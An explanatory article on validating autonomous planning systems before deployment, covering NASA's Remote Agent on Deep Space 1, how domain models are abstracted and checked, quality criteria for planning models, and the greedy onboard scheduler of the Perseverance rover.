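# Validating autonomous systems before deployment

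## What must be shown before a system runs without human help

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Some spacecraft, driverless cars, unmanned aircraft and software agents work this way. An ordinary machine has an operator who chooses each step and can stop if something seems wrong. Nobody checks an autonomous system's decisions before they take effect, so its developers have to show in advance that it will behave as designed.

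Engineers divide this work into verification, which checks that a system meets its written requirements, and validation, which checks that the requirements and the system fit the real task and the real world. Pecheur's *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA* repeats the shorthand that verification checks whether software "does things right" and validation checks whether it "does the right things". The distinction depends on what counts as a requirement, and engineers often use "validation" to mean both.

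In May 1999, NASA gave control of Deep Space 1, a probe testing twelve new technologies in flight, to an autonomous system called the Remote Agent. NASA's Ames Research Center and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory had developed the system together. *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* (Smith, Feather and Muscettola, 2000) describes the flight as the first time an artificially intelligent agent controlled a NASA spacecraft. The Remote Agent wrote its own plans on board and executed them before anyone on the ground could intervene, so engineers had to find any problems with the plans during testing.

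### How the Remote Agent worked

According to Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, a large and skilled ground team usually commands a spacecraft by writing a time-ordered sequence of commands for each activity, making sure the sequence respects every operating constraint the team knows of. The Remote Agent instead received goals and had to work out the rest itself. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) reports that the stored goals for the flight consisted of an hour of navigation work each day and at most twelve hours of thrust from the ion engine.

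Planning starts with the executive, the program that carries out plans. At the start of a run, it puts the spacecraft into an idle state that the craft can safely hold indefinitely. It then requests a plan, giving the spacecraft's current state and the new plan's start time, usually one to four hours ahead. A small module called the mission manager adds the goals for the next part of the mission. The planner begins with only the starting state and the goals, adds activities and constraints, and goes back to try another choice when it finds a conflict. During the search, it also queries two other onboard programs. The navigation software supplies details of the thrusting and of the asteroid pictures that it needs to determine the craft's position. The attitude control software returns the length of each turn and whether the turn is legal.

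The finished plan is a set of parallel timelines for things such as attitude, camera mode and power, with a start and an end for every activity and state. The executive breaks each task in the plan into commands for the ordinary flight software. For example, it turns the task of taking navigation pictures into a series of single exposures, and checks throughout that the camera stays on.

The fault-diagnosis program, Livingstone, receives the commands that the executive issues and simplified sensor readings from the spacecraft. It uses a model of how each component behaves when it works and when it fails to predict what the sensors should show after each command. If the readings differ from the prediction, it searches for the most likely failure that would explain them and sends that diagnosis to the executive, along with a repair if the executive requests one.

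If the executive switches the camera on and the sensors still show that it is off, Livingstone may recommend sending the command again or resetting a device. If that works, the plan continues, because its tasks have some slack in their timing. If every repair fails, the executive discards the rest of the plan, puts the spacecraft on standby and sends the planner a new starting state in which the camera is unusable. The planner then writes a new plan for the damaged spacecraft, one that nobody has seen or tested. Nayak and colleagues report that people saw this ability to put together new, untested sequences as a risk of the whole approach.

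The planner's information about the spacecraft sits mostly in its domain model, a written description of the objects, states, actions and constraints that the planner reasons over. In the entry for firing the ion engine, for example, thrusting must fall wholly inside a period when the spacecraft points in one constant direction, the engine must be on standby immediately before and after, and the activity draws 2,416 watts. The search program contains nothing about engines or cameras. Bernard and colleagues count this separation as a benefit, since a later mission can keep the search program and write a new model. Testers therefore have to check both, because even a perfect search program will reliably produce faulty plans if the model is faulty.

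### What makes a plan correct

Smith and colleagues reduce the planner's possible failures to two. The planner can fail to converge, meaning it finds no plan within its time limit, or it can return a wrong plan.

A plan is wrong if it commands the spacecraft in a way the requirements forbid. Three conditions together rule out wrong plans: the requirements completely and correctly describe what the spacecraft needs, every plan that obeys the domain model meets those requirements, and the planner returns only plans that obey the model. The conclusion follows easily from these conditions, so the work is in showing that they hold.

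One of the Remote Agent's actual constraints, that the camera must not take pictures while the engine is thrusting, shows how each condition can fail. If the engineers had forgotten to write it down as a requirement, a plan that did both at once would have passed every check. If they had written it down but left it out of the model, the planner could have scheduled the two together. If the model had included it, a bug in the search program could still have let the planner violate it. All three errors allow the same bad plan, but fixing the first requires talking to the camera engineers, the second editing the model, and the third debugging the code.

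The Remote Agent team gathered different evidence for each condition. Spacecraft engineers reviewed the requirements in plain English. Ideally, the team would then have proved that the model entailed these requirements, but Smith and colleagues considered that problem "almost certainly undecidable in general", so the team generated plans and checked those instead. A program served as the test oracle, which is whatever decides if the outcome of a test run was correct. It compared each plan with the requirements, restated in formal logic. It also translated the model's own constraints into logic and checked the plan against them, which tested whether the planner enforced its model.

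Checking individual plans provides evidence about untested plans only if the tested ones are a fair sample. Testers assess this by coverage, which is how much of the possible behaviour a set of tests exercises. They usually sort inputs into classes that should produce the same kind of behaviour, and a test set has full coverage when it includes at least one input from every class. Smith and colleagues knew of no coverage measure suited to planners, so they used an informal one, though the planner showed no faults in flight.

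No comparable chain of logic shows that the planner will always converge. The number of possible plans grows exponentially, so there will always be some inputs for which a good plan exists but the planner cannot find it in time. Testers can only aim to show that it converges on all of the most likely inputs and a high proportion of the others. The consequences of a failure to converge depend on the mission. Deep Space 1 could wait in its idle state, but a probe that must fire its engine at a particular hour to enter orbit cannot wait.

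A correct plan also needs a program that carries it out correctly. The only serious in-flight fault that originated in the Remote Agent itself was a deadlock in its executive, the program that carries out plans.

### Why tests for command sequences do not carry over

With a conventional controller, the operator sends a sequence of commands and the software runs it. A tester can connect equipment to the same command channel, run each sequence and compare the outputs with the expected ones. If something unexpected happens in flight, experts on the ground choose the response, so testers don't have to check whether the software can choose well.

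Pecheur gives several reasons why this stops working once the software makes the choice. The control loop closes on board, so testers have fewer places to attach equipment and no simple way to steer the system into a chosen situation. The program must contain, at least implicitly, a response to any combination of events, and the number of combinations multiplies as the system grows. Its parts also run at the same time and interact, so the same inputs can lead to different executions depending on which part runs first. A scenario that passes a test once may therefore fail the next time.

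The Remote Agent's planner had too many possible combinations of inputs to test them all. Smith and colleagues describe these inputs by twenty parameters, several of them with infinite or very large ranges. The testers tried only a few values of each, such as three thrust levels and six turn durations, but even these give roughly 30 billion combinations, including ones that operating rules exclude. On one of the testbeds that most resembled the spacecraft, Nayak and colleagues could run ten tests in four weeks.

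Testers of traditional flight software could aim to exercise every path through the code. Smith, Millar and colleagues (1999), in *Validation and verification of the remote agent for spacecraft autonomy*, rejected that approach as infeasible for software that must respond well in an immense number of situations. Executing every line of the search program would also reveal little about whether the model allows the camera to run while the engine thrusts. In conventional practice, engineers use the flight rules to check sequences that people have written. In the Remote Agent, the model encoded those rules and the planner generated the sequences from them, so if a rule was missing, the spacecraft could carry out a sequence that violated it.

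A backup copy of the software doesn't help much either. Pecheur points out that almost all software failures come from design mistakes, and an identical copy has the same mistakes. Backups are more useful for hardware, which wears out at random, so a spare part will probably still work when the original fails.

Bernard and colleagues, who were among the Remote Agent's developers, argued that it posed the same risks as any flight software. They pointed out that attitude control and fault protection already act on the spacecraft's current state without waiting for an operator, and that engineers can predict their behaviour within certain bounds and gain confidence in them by testing. This is a fair point, and it shows that autonomy does not begin with artificial intelligence. But the comparison is weaker than they suggested, because an attitude controller repeatedly makes one narrow kind of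 decision, while the planner composed days of activity across the engine, the camera and the attitude of the craft. Bernard and colleagues also conceded that nobody had experience of developing and validating such a combination.

### Does validation hold autonomy back?

Pecheur wrote that NASA still left nearly all control of space missions to people on the ground because the missions demand very high reliability, and software that could take over is very hard to design, develop and validate.

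The fullest official treatment is the National Research Council's *Autonomy Research for Civil Aviation* (2014). Its committee listed fourteen barriers to "increasingly autonomous" aircraft and air traffic systems, and found existing methods of verification and validation insufficient for the advanced systems. Guidance that the US Federal Aviation Administration applied to airborne software called for examining and testing every logic path, and the committee saw no way to do this for the most complex programs. Systems that learn posed a further problem because their response to the same input changes over time, so a test result may not repeat.

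The committee declined to rank its fourteen barriers, but it singled out four as particularly challenging: verification and validation, the certification process, decision making by adaptive or nondeterministic systems, and trust in those systems. Validation matters more to the committee's case than being one of fourteen barriers suggests, because by its account the other three overlap heavily with it. Regulators cannot certify advanced technology without robust verification and validation. Adaptive decision making is difficult largely because it lacks accepted practices for design and testing. Trust also requires verification and validation, though the committee thought these would not be enough to create it.

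Defence reviews also identify testing as a challenge, but in less detail. The Department of Defense (2018) lists testing, verification and validation among four technical challenge areas for autonomy, alongside human interaction, teaming between machines, and machine reasoning and perception. ExecutiveGov reported that a summer study on autonomy by the Defense Science Board (2016), which advises the department, called for new frameworks for testing, modelling and simulation, and changes to engineering, acquisition, security and the workforce. In *Trustworthy Autonomy*, Porter, Bieber and colleagues reviewed a decade of such efforts and complained that they had only partly addressed how the department would certify these systems.

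All of this is expert opinion, and including a problem in a list is weak evidence of how much it hinders projects. A count of projects that stalled because nobody could validate their systems would be much better evidence.

Ten years after the aviation study, *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) set out the consensus of a working group of the engineering society IEEE. Martin Feather, a co-author, had helped to test the Remote Agent's planner. The group still held that situations vary too much for exhaustive testing to be the main method, and it still called for techniques to verify planners that work out their actions on the fly. It attributed the difficulty to uncertainty, since nobody can model features of the world that nobody has anticipated, and to context, since the right action may depend on law, ethics and social expectations.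 It also found it unclear how to verify that a system's internal picture of its surroundings matches them. The Remote Agent had the same modelling problem in deep space, which is a more orderly environment. The paper covers verification but not validation or certification. Its writers specialise in the subject, and specialists usually consider their own subject important.

Developers' own accounts are therefore a useful check. In *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development*, Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who build autonomous systems or use models to develop software. The responses were collected from April to June 2019, and fewer than forty people answered any question on verification and validation. Of the 33 who answered the question about tools for checking their models, eight (24 percent) used any, 55 percent did not, and the rest said the question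 did not apply. Most relied on testing, simulation or manual review, and only 6 percent reported no checking at all. Of 32 respondents, 56 percent had specifically verified and validated the autonomous functions. Only 24 percent of 41 systems had gone through certification, although 45 percent of respondents to an earlier question worked on applications where a failure would be hazardous or catastrophic.

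These figures do not fit well with the claim that validation blocks autonomy. The respondents had built their systems, and for each kind of task at least half of the autonomous components ran with full autonomy. But a survey of people who have built autonomous systems will tend to miss cancelled projects. The researchers also did not ask about the claim directly, and validation was not among the six possible difficulties they asked about. Developers reported moderate or major trouble with system complexity for 67 percent of components and with uncertainty in the environment for 57 percent. Both make a system harder to validate and harder to build, and the survey cannot separate the two effects. Only 12 percent of the components used machine learning, so the results provide little evidence about the learned systems that have spread since.

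There is a good case that other obstacles matter as much as validation. The National Research Council committee warned that law, public policy, and public worries over privacy and safety could significantly impede adoption. Some obstacles would remain even after a perfect test programme. Radio bandwidth would still be limited, and households that object to cameras overhead would still object. Testing also cannot settle who should be liable when there is no pilot, since aviation rules assumed that the pilot alone was responsible for how the automation on board was used. The importance of public trust is harder to judge. Developers in the 2019 survey reported serious trouble with people's lack of trust for only 15 percent of components, but they were describing their own projects, not the public's view. To help win acceptance, the Remote Agent team made familiarising spacecraft engineers with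 the approach as important a goal as the flight demonstration.

The evidence supports the view that weak validation can stop a system from running where a regulator or mission manager must approve it first. In aviation, overcoming several of the other barriers depends on solving validation. The evidence does not show that validation is the largest barrier overall.

Cost is not really a separate explanation, because so much of it is the cost of validation. Pecheur observed that testing a complex system often takes more resources than developing it. The aviation committee similarly said that nobody will be able to afford small unmanned aircraft unless verification and validation are cheap.

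## Designing the domain model so that it can be validated

How much testing a planner needs depends partly on how engineers write its domain model. If the model distinguishes fewer situations, testers have fewer to cover, and if its constraints follow a regular form, a program can do some of the checking. These design choices have drawbacks. Usually, either the planner can no longer find some good plans or somebody has to validate extra parts.

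### Keeping the model separate from the search

The Remote Agent's model was small. *Planning in Interplanetary Space* (Jónsson, Morris et al., 2000) reports 18 state variables, attributes of the spacecraft that change over time, such as its attitude or the mode of its camera. The paper's figures for the separate subsystems add up to 48 constraints. Spacecraft engineers can read all of these, though not every plan that a planner might build from them. Reading the constraints only helps if they describe the spacecraft and nothing else.

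Jónsson and colleagues wanted the model to describe only what is possible on the spacecraft, and a separate set of search rules to steer the planner towards what is desirable. The first kind of knowledge comes from systems engineers, who understand how the camera and engine work, and the second from mission operators, who know good ways of solving planning problems. If a modeller mixes the two, an engineer checking the camera constraints also has to understand how the planner searches. When they are separate, a new search rule may change the planner's speed but shouldn't alter which plans the model permits, so nobody has to review the constraints again.

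In practice the team could not keep the two separate. Some logically correct models were far too slow because the planner had to search at length to discover simple facts, such as that an activity was the first in a run of similar ones. The modellers usually fixed this by adding variables to the model and having the search rules set them, which ruled out unwanted alternatives early.

For example, the planner had to schedule the right total amount of thrust, but each search rule could use only information about the item it was applied to. The modellers therefore added a timeline that kept a running total. With a limit of 100 units, thrusts of 40, 40 and 20 would produce entries running from 0 to 40, 40 to 80 and 80 to 100. This timeline is bookkeeping for the planner, so an engineer can't check it against the engine's documentation the way they can check the engine's power draw.

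Jónsson and colleagues report that such additions made the model fragile, especially early in the project. When the team changed the test scenario, the planner could no longer find plans within its limits. Separation is still a sensible aim, but the Remote Agent shows that it conflicts with speed. Simplifying the search is another way to reduce the need for such additions.

### Choosing how coarse the states are

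A domain model always leaves out most of what happens on a spacecraft. Frank (2013), in *The Challenge of Verification and Validation of Automated Planning Systems*, illustrates this with a change of pointing direction, which engineers call a slew. His model describes a turn from one direction to another with these conditions:

- The spacecraft points in the old direction when the turn starts.
- The processor is on at the start and throughout the turn.
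- The angle to the Sun is at least 45 degrees at the start and throughout.
- The spacecraft is communicating with the ground at the start and throughout.
- The battery holds at least 2 units at the start.

The turn has three effects. At the start, the battery loses 2 units and the spacecraft stops pointing in the old direction. At the end, the spacecraft points in the new direction. A turn from a navigation satellite to the Moon with 4 units in the battery meets every condition and leaves 2 units. The same turn is not allowed with 1.5 units or without a radio link, and a turn from the Moon to the Sun fails because it reduces the sun angle to zero.

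Even this short description has gaps that a reviewer should notice. None of the three effects changes the sun angle, so another part of the model has to supply the angle for each direction. Otherwise, the model would allow the planner to point the spacecraft straight at the Sun. Frank also quotes a flight rule that requires the Sun to be more than 45 degrees from one axis of the spacecraft at the end of a turn. The flight software allows a turn to pass through the forbidden zone, although planners should avoid this if possible. The slew model is therefore stricter than the rule during the turn, but slightly looser at the limit, because it accepts exactly 45 degrees.

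The directions in the model are also a simplification. A real attitude consists of three continuous angles, one around each axis of the spacecraft, but the model has only names such as "Moon" and "Earth", so somebody has to define which angles count as pointing at the Moon. In Frank's example, the spacecraft counts as pointing only if its rate of rotation about every axis is below a cutoff. If one rate exceeds the cutoff for a millisecond, the state changes from pointing to slewing, and he notes that the definition has to spell this out. The model's single action "slew" also has to be translated into several commands that select a thruster mode, enable the thrusters and fire them. Either translation can be wrong even if the model is right. For example, if the cutoff is too high, the spacecraft may count as pointing at the Moon while it is still drifting.

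Frank defines abstraction as a mapping to a smaller set of values. For one variable, a function maps the set X of real values to a set Y of model values, with |X| > |Y|, where the bars mean the number of members in the set. Engineers can also replace n variables with m variables, where m is smaller than n. They must still end up with fewer combinations:

|Y₁| × |Y₂| × … × |Yₘ| < |X₁| × |X₂| × … × |Xₙ|

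(Frank's slide reverses this inequality.) Reducing the number of variables would not be enough on its own, since a modeller could combine two variables into one with as many values as the pair had combinations.

A domain model can be much simpler than the system it describes. Frank reports that NASA's lunar orbiter LADEE had about 25,000 items of telemetry and other data, while its planning model had 27 states and 21 numerical resources. About 600 spacecraft commands correspond to 122 activities in the model. Even so, the model is about 12,000 lines long.

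#### An invented example of rounding

Suppose a spacecraft can point in 5 directions, its processor and radio can each be on or off, and its battery holds from 0 to 4 units. Each direction has a fixed sun angle, so the angle adds no states. Recording charge in whole units gives the battery 5 levels and the model 5 × 2 × 2 × 5 = 100 states. Recording it in steps of 0.01 gives the battery 401 levels and the model 5 × 2 × 2 × 401 = 8,020 states. Leaving aside the sun limit, testing every permitted turn would take 60 tests in the coarse model and 4,020 in the fine one.

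Suppose the real charge is 1.5 units. If the model rounds this up to 2, the battery condition holds and the planner can schedule a turn that the battery cannot support. Rounding down to 1 correctly prevents the planner from scheduling the turn.

Rounding down also has a drawback, but only when an activity uses a fraction of a unit. Suppose taking a picture uses 0.3 units. A conservative model has to round this up to 1. After three pictures on a full battery, the spacecraft has 3.1 units left but the model records 1, so the planner can't schedule a turn that would be safe. The error grows with every picture, so it affects long plans more than short ones.

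Rounding up therefore produces wrong plans, and rounding down makes the planner miss good ones. A wrong plan can damage the spacecraft, so rounding down is usually better unless the mission must not miss the turn.

The battery's range can also be divided into unequal steps. If turns are the only activity that uses charge, the model only needs to record whether the battery has enough for no turns, one turn or two. Three levels are then sufficient: below 2 units, from 2 up to but not including 4, and exactly 4. This gives 60 states and no rounding errors. These levels no longer work when the camera is added, because a picture may or may not take the charge below a boundary. Steps of 0.1 would handle both activities with 820 states, and the only rounding error would be in the first battery reading. The right level of detail therefore depends on which actions the model contains, and adding an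 action can make an existing abstraction unsafe.

#### Leaving things out altogether

Modellers can also omit a variable. Frank describes a model that leaves out the processor. In simulation, some turns succeed, but turns don't happen when the processor is off. One repair is to add the processor to the model and require it to be on, which doubles the number of states. Another is to leave the model alone and have the software that translates plans into commands switch the processor on before each turn. This keeps the model small, but the planner can't account for the power the processor uses.

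The Remote Agent's modellers left out the geometry of turns and had the planner get each turn's expected duration from the attitude control software. This simplified the model but moved the uncertainty into the planner's inputs. A turn's duration depends on where the spacecraft is, and nobody knew its exact path before the flight, so Smith and colleagues had to test a range of possible durations.

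Some researchers now use language models to decide which details a domain model should leave out. In *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* (2025), a language model receives a detailed domain model and writes a more abstract one. A program checks the syntax, and a planner tries to produce a plan. Human experts then compare the result with an abstract model written by a knowledge engineer, to check that it keeps all the necessary details and no others. The planner can't check this, because it would easily find a plan even if the model left out a necessary detail such as the system's battery.

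### Writing constraints as declarations

The Remote Agent's constraints had a standard form: if one activity or state appears in the plan, another must also appear, in a stated relation to it in time. For example, if the engine thrusts, the plan must contain a period of constant pointing that covers the whole thrust. Smith and colleagues write this as

A → B ∧ R(A, B)

Here A is the thrust, B is the period of pointing and R is the relation "falls within". The arrow means "if A, then", and ∧ means "and". Because every constraint had this form, the team's checking program could convert them into logic automatically, so nobody had to write the checks by hand or rewrite them after each change to the model.

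Jónsson and colleagues describe the full form of each activity's constraint as Γ₁ ∨ Γ₂ ∨ … ∨ Γₙ, where ∨ means "or". Each Γ is a complete list of the other activities and states that must accompany the activity, and a plan has to satisfy at least one list. Every list must also name what comes immediately before and after the activity on the activity's timeline, so a finished plan can't leave a gap in which, for example, the camera's state is undefined.

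The designers allowed only two kinds of relation in these lists. A relation could require two activities to share a value, such as the direction of thrust and the direction of pointing, or it could limit the time between their starts and ends. These constraints were quick to check because a finished plan left only the exact times open, and a fast standard method can determine whether any set of times satisfies constraints this simple. But each relation covers only two activities, so it cannot directly express a total over many, which helps explain why thrust needed its own timeline.

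Automatic conversion also copies any mistakes in the model into the checks. If a modeller types 4.5 degrees where the sun limit should be 45, the converted check will accept a turn that ends 10 degrees from the Sun. The Remote Agent team therefore also checked plans against requirements that spacecraft engineers had reviewed separately.

Some rules are hard to state in a domain model. The most common language for these models is the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). McCluskey, Vaquero and Vallati (2017), in *Engineering Knowledge for Automated Planning*, criticise it for having few built-in features that help to prevent bugs, such as state invariants, which are conditions that must hold in every state. Modellers who use PDDL often leave these conditions unwritten or have to write them in a different notation.

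Invariants are worth the effort because a few checks can cover a huge number of states. *Issues in Planning Domain Model Engineering* (McCluskey, Vaquero and Vallati, 2016) describes how a modelling tool called GIPO checked that each action preserves them. For example, one invariant is that the spacecraft never points in two directions at once. Frank's slew preserves it by removing the old direction before adding the new one. If the starting state satisfies the invariant and every action preserves it, then it holds in every state the planner can reach, and nobody has to list those states. If a modeller forgets to remove the old direction, the check fails on that one action.

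Recent engineering work moves some checks earlier. Engineers often describe a whole machine in a general notation called SysML before anyone writes a planning model. *Integrating AI Planning Semantics into SysML System Models* (2025) adds planning terms to that notation, along with a rule that no two types of object may have the same name. A program then generates the PDDL file. *Bridging Engineering and AI Planning through Model-Based Knowledge Transformation* (2025) takes a similar approach to production systems and checks parameters and types for completeness during the conversion. Generating the planner's model automatically should reduce copying errors, but it won't reveal a wrong number in the engineering description, because the program will copy that number into the planner's model.

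### Keeping the planner's inputs stable

Models change throughout a project, and a change can break unrelated tests. The Remote Agent's test cases used files that listed the goals and the starting state. The model determined which parameters each entry needed, so when a modeller added a parameter to a goal, the testers had to update every file containing that goal. In one version of the software, the goal for a navigation window gained eight parameters. If the testers missed a change, a test could fail only because its file was out of date, or pass when the intended input would have made it fail.

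Most of the new parameters carried values that new constraints or search rules needed. Since the testers had no reason to set these values, the team introduced "private parameters", which did not appear in the input files. The mission manager, the module that supplied the goals, added these parameters automatically, and the planner worked out their values from the other parameters. Smith and colleagues report that this cut the number of parameter changes that disrupted testing from 30 to 10.

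Private parameters kept the model's internal additions from spreading into the test files, but they did not make the model itself simpler, and reviewers still had to understand those additions. Private parameters may also make some faults harder to isolate, because a tester can't set a private value directly to see what happens.

The starting state caused a similar problem because both its contents and its file format changed often. The testers negotiated a separate test interface with the developers of the executive, whose code already contained functions for generating the starting state. The test program sent inputs to those functions, which produced a file with the current contents and format. But the developers then had to keep another interface stable while they changed the code behind it. Changes to inputs and interfaces took up about half the test effort in each cycle, and Smith and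 colleagues recommend agreeing on test interfaces like this one during design.

They also suggest a formal description of each input file, which the Remote Agent lacked, so that a program could reject a file with the wrong format before a test began. A simplified version of the domain model could similarly be used to identify goals that are impossible from the given starting state. Both checks would have caught mistakes in the tests before anyone spent time investigating them as mistakes in the planner.

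### Defining a safe idle state

A planner may have to start from any state the spacecraft can be in, so every possible starting state needs testing. In the Remote Agent's model, four parts of the starting state could vary. The executive's activity and the attitude each had three possible values, and the camera switch and the camera's health each had two, making 36 combinations.

Using idle states reduced the number of starting states the planner had to handle. A failure could happen during almost any activity, but the executive put the spacecraft into one of four idle states before asking for a new plan. The testers' rules for these cases fixed the attitude towards Earth but let the camera be on or off and healthy or faulty, which would explain why there were four. The 12-hour scenario also always began from an idle state. The six-day scenario benefited less, because a plan that followed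 normally from the previous one could start from any permitted state.

The idle state also makes it less serious when the planner fails to find a plan, because the spacecraft can wait. Modellers can therefore make cautious choices, such as rounding the battery level down, even though these occasionally leave the planner without a plan.

These benefits hold only if the spacecraft can stay idle indefinitely without harm and the executive can reach an idle state from any failure, even with broken equipment. Both claims have to be validated, which moves much of the burden from the planner to the executive, the component that deadlocked in flight. Going idle also interrupts the mission, since the spacecraft makes no progress towards its remaining goals until it has a new plan.

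### Criteria for a good domain model

McCluskey and colleagues propose five criteria for judging whether choices like these have produced a good model. The table explains them in plain terms, using invented faults in a slew model as examples.

| Criterion | What it requires | A fault that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | There is some possible world in which everything in the model is true | A turn requires the radio to be both on and off |
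| Accuracy | Everything in the model is true of the application, as the requirements describe it | The model gives the cost of a turn as 1 unit when it is 2 |
| Completeness | For the problems that the planner must solve, the model permits all acceptable plans and no others | The model has no action for turning towards Earth |
| Adequacy | The modelling language can express what the requirements demand | The language has no numbers, so the model cannot include battery charge |
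| Operationality | A particular planner can find an acceptable plan with the time and memory available | The battery has so many levels that the planner runs out of time |

A model can violate completeness by allowing unacceptable plans as well as by excluding acceptable ones. For example, rounding a charge of 1.5 up to 2 allows an unacceptable plan, while counting a picture as a whole unit excludes an acceptable one.

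A model can also be complete without being accurate. It might describe an instrument the spacecraft does not have, and the plans will still be correct if no required problem involves that instrument. The mistake becomes dangerous when the mission's goals change, so a team that expects new goals should check the model's accuracy as well as the plans.

McCluskey and colleagues explain how to check the accuracy of a domain model written in PDDL. The checker lists every specific version of each action, such as a turn from Earth to the Moon, and translates its conditions and effects into statements about the real application. The checker then determines whether the action is possible when the conditions hold and whether it would have the stated effects. Five named directions give only 20 turns to examine. Continuous angles would give infinitely many, so using coarse states makes the check possible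 and also reduces the work.

Operationality is the least stable criterion. McCluskey and colleagues note that a different planner, a new compiler or a new version of the operating system can affect it, even if the model doesn't change. It can also conflict with expert review. Vallati and McCluskey observed in *A Quality Framework for Automated Planning Knowledge Models* (2021) that engineers usually rewrite a validated model to make planning faster, and that automatic rewriting tends to make the model harder for people to understand. If so, the planner is using a different model from the one the experts approved, and someone has to show that the two permit the same plans or repeat the tests on the faster one.

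None of the five criteria will reveal a missing requirement, because each either takes the requirements as given or does not use them. They are also definitions, and the 2017 paper did not test whether models that satisfy them lead to fewer failures.

#### Measuring the criteria

Researchers who study programs that learn domain models from recorded behaviour have since developed numerical measures. *Evaluating Planning Model-Learning Algorithms* (Stern, Lamanna, Vallati and colleagues, 2025) compares what a model permits with what is actually possible. Of the states in which the model permits an action, precision is the share in which the action is possible. Of the states in which the action is possible, recall is the share in which the model permits it.

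Suppose testers try a slew at eight battery charges, from 0.5 to 4 units in steps of 0.5, with every other condition met. The slew is actually possible at five of them, those of 2 units or more. A model that rounds 1.5 up to 2 permits it at six, so its precision is 5/6, or 83 percent, and its recall is 100 percent. A model that requires 3 units permits it at only three, so its precision is 100 percent and its recall is 60 percent. On a spacecraft, low precision is usually the more dangerous fault, so averaging the two figures would hide the more important one. But high precision alone is easy to achieve, because under the paper's definitions a model that never permits an action scores 100 percent.

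Stern and colleagues also measure how well a model works with a planner, which they connect to operationality. Their "solving ratio" is the share of test problems that a given planner can solve with the model within fixed limits, and their "false plan ratio" covers plans that do not work. They list nine earlier learning methods, and researchers had measured failed plans for only two of them. More often, researchers compared the text of the learned model with that of a reference model. This can mislead, because a model missing a single effect may look almost perfect but be useless, and one with many redundant conditions may look bad but work well.

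People who use language models to write domain models have adopted tests that come close to the definition of completeness. *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain* (2026) takes plans made with a reference model and checks them in the generated model, then does the reverse. If the reference plans work in the generated model but many of the generated model's plans fail in the reference, the generated model is probably too permissive. The opposite result suggests it is too restrictive. *SPAR* (2025) applies the same two-way test to models for drones. The test is weaker than completeness because it covers only a sample of plans, while completeness concerns all of them.

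Two papers show why a good score on one measure should not be taken as evidence of a good score on another. *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (2026) gives language models flawed domain models to repair. It measures both how closely the repairs match the correct ones and how many tests the repaired model passes, and treats a close match as insufficient unless nearly all the tests pass. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) studies problem files, which contain the starting state and goals, rather than domain models. It found that repeated repair made more of the files work but improved their structural match with the reference files by at most 0.017. A planner can evidently succeed with a file that describes a somewhat different problem from the one its user had in mind.

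Most of these measures require a correct reference model. Researchers have one for standard test problems, but a team building a new spacecraft does not. The measures of Stern and colleagues don't need a reference model, but someone must be able to attempt each action and observe the result. Before launch, the team has to do this on a simulator or a testbed, and a score from a simulator is only as reliable as the simulator.

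## Simplifying the search and limiting what a bad decision can do

Engineers can also reduce testing without changing the domain model. They can make the planner's search so simple that people can predict its results, and they can put simpler software between the planner and the hardware to stop a bad plan from doing damage. NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in February 2021, relies on both.

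### How Perseverance plans its day

Mars rovers are hard to run efficiently because they can rarely communicate with Earth and because some of what they do is hard to predict, especially how long each activity will take. *Prototyping an Onboard Scheduler for the Mars 2020 Rover* (Rabideau and Benowitz, 2017) gives these as the reasons for moving some decisions on board. Until then, operators had sent each rover a fixed timetable with generous time allowances. *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover* (Gaines, Chien and colleagues, 2022) reports that, with these allowances, overruns cancelled later activities in only one plan in a hundred. But the allowances also left a lot of idle time. On the earlier rover Curiosity, blocks of commands finished more than 20 percent early on average, and the rover then stayed awake, using energy, until the next fixed start.

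With the onboard planner, operators send a list of activities instead. Each has a priority, a window of permitted times and an expected use of resources, and some depend on others. The planner chooses the times and adds the heating and sleep periods. It has much less freedom than the Remote Agent's planner, because people still decide what the rover may do.

The planner keeps a timeline for each resource, such as battery charge or peak power, which projects how much of it the schedule will use. It then builds the schedule as follows:

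1. It takes the activity with the highest priority that it has not yet considered.
2. It starts with the permitted window and removes every start time that would break a resource limit or a dependency.
3. It checks whether the necessary heating and waking time will also fit.
4. If everything fits, it places the activity and updates the timelines. If not, it leaves the activity out.
5. It goes on to the next activity and never moves or deletes one that it has already placed.

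*The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner* (Gaines, 2025) describes the planner's search as greedy, with no lookahead or backtracking. The planner places each activity without considering the ones that remain, and it doesn't return to an earlier choice when a later activity fails to fit.

#### Valid plans that the planner misses

Suppose a soil measurement and a set of pictures each take an hour and can't overlap, and the planner gives each activity the earliest free start. The soil measurement can start any time from 10:00 to 12:00, and the planner schedules it first, at 10:00. The pictures must start between 10:00 and 10:30 to catch the right light, but the measurement runs until 11:00, so the planner drops the pictures.

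A valid plan existed, with the pictures at 10:00 and the measurement at 11:00. A planner that backtracks, like the Remote Agent's, could have moved the measurement. Perseverance's planner finds this plan only if the operators give the pictures a higher priority or forbid the measurement to start before 11:00.

This moves some of the difficulty to the operators, who must set the priorities before they know how the day will go. Gaines and colleagues call this quite challenging, because activities can end in many ways and the planner may therefore run in many different circumstances. They built a prototype tool that simulates a plan many times with varying durations, to help operators choose the priorities.

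#### Why the designers accepted this

The Mars 2020 planner does not backtrack to revise earlier choices, mainly because the rover's computer is slow. Its processor runs at 133 MHz and handles about 90 software tasks. According to *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars* (Reich and Chien, 2025), avoiding backtracking keeps the planner's estimated run time below 30 seconds. For example, if ten activities each have six possible start times, placing them one at a time takes at most 60 checks, but a search that can revise every choice may have to go through 6¹⁰ combinations, or about 60 million.

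A search this simple is also easier to analyse. Reich and Chien give a formula for the planner's computing work in which the number of activities, n, appears only as n, n² and n³. If nothing else changes, doubling the number of activities multiplies the work by at most eight. The developers also showed that the search always stops, because the size of the input limits every part of it. To guarantee this, they removed a root-finding routine, which repeats a calculation until the answer is close enough and may never stop. They replaced it with a table of heating times, which takes the same time to consult whatever the input.

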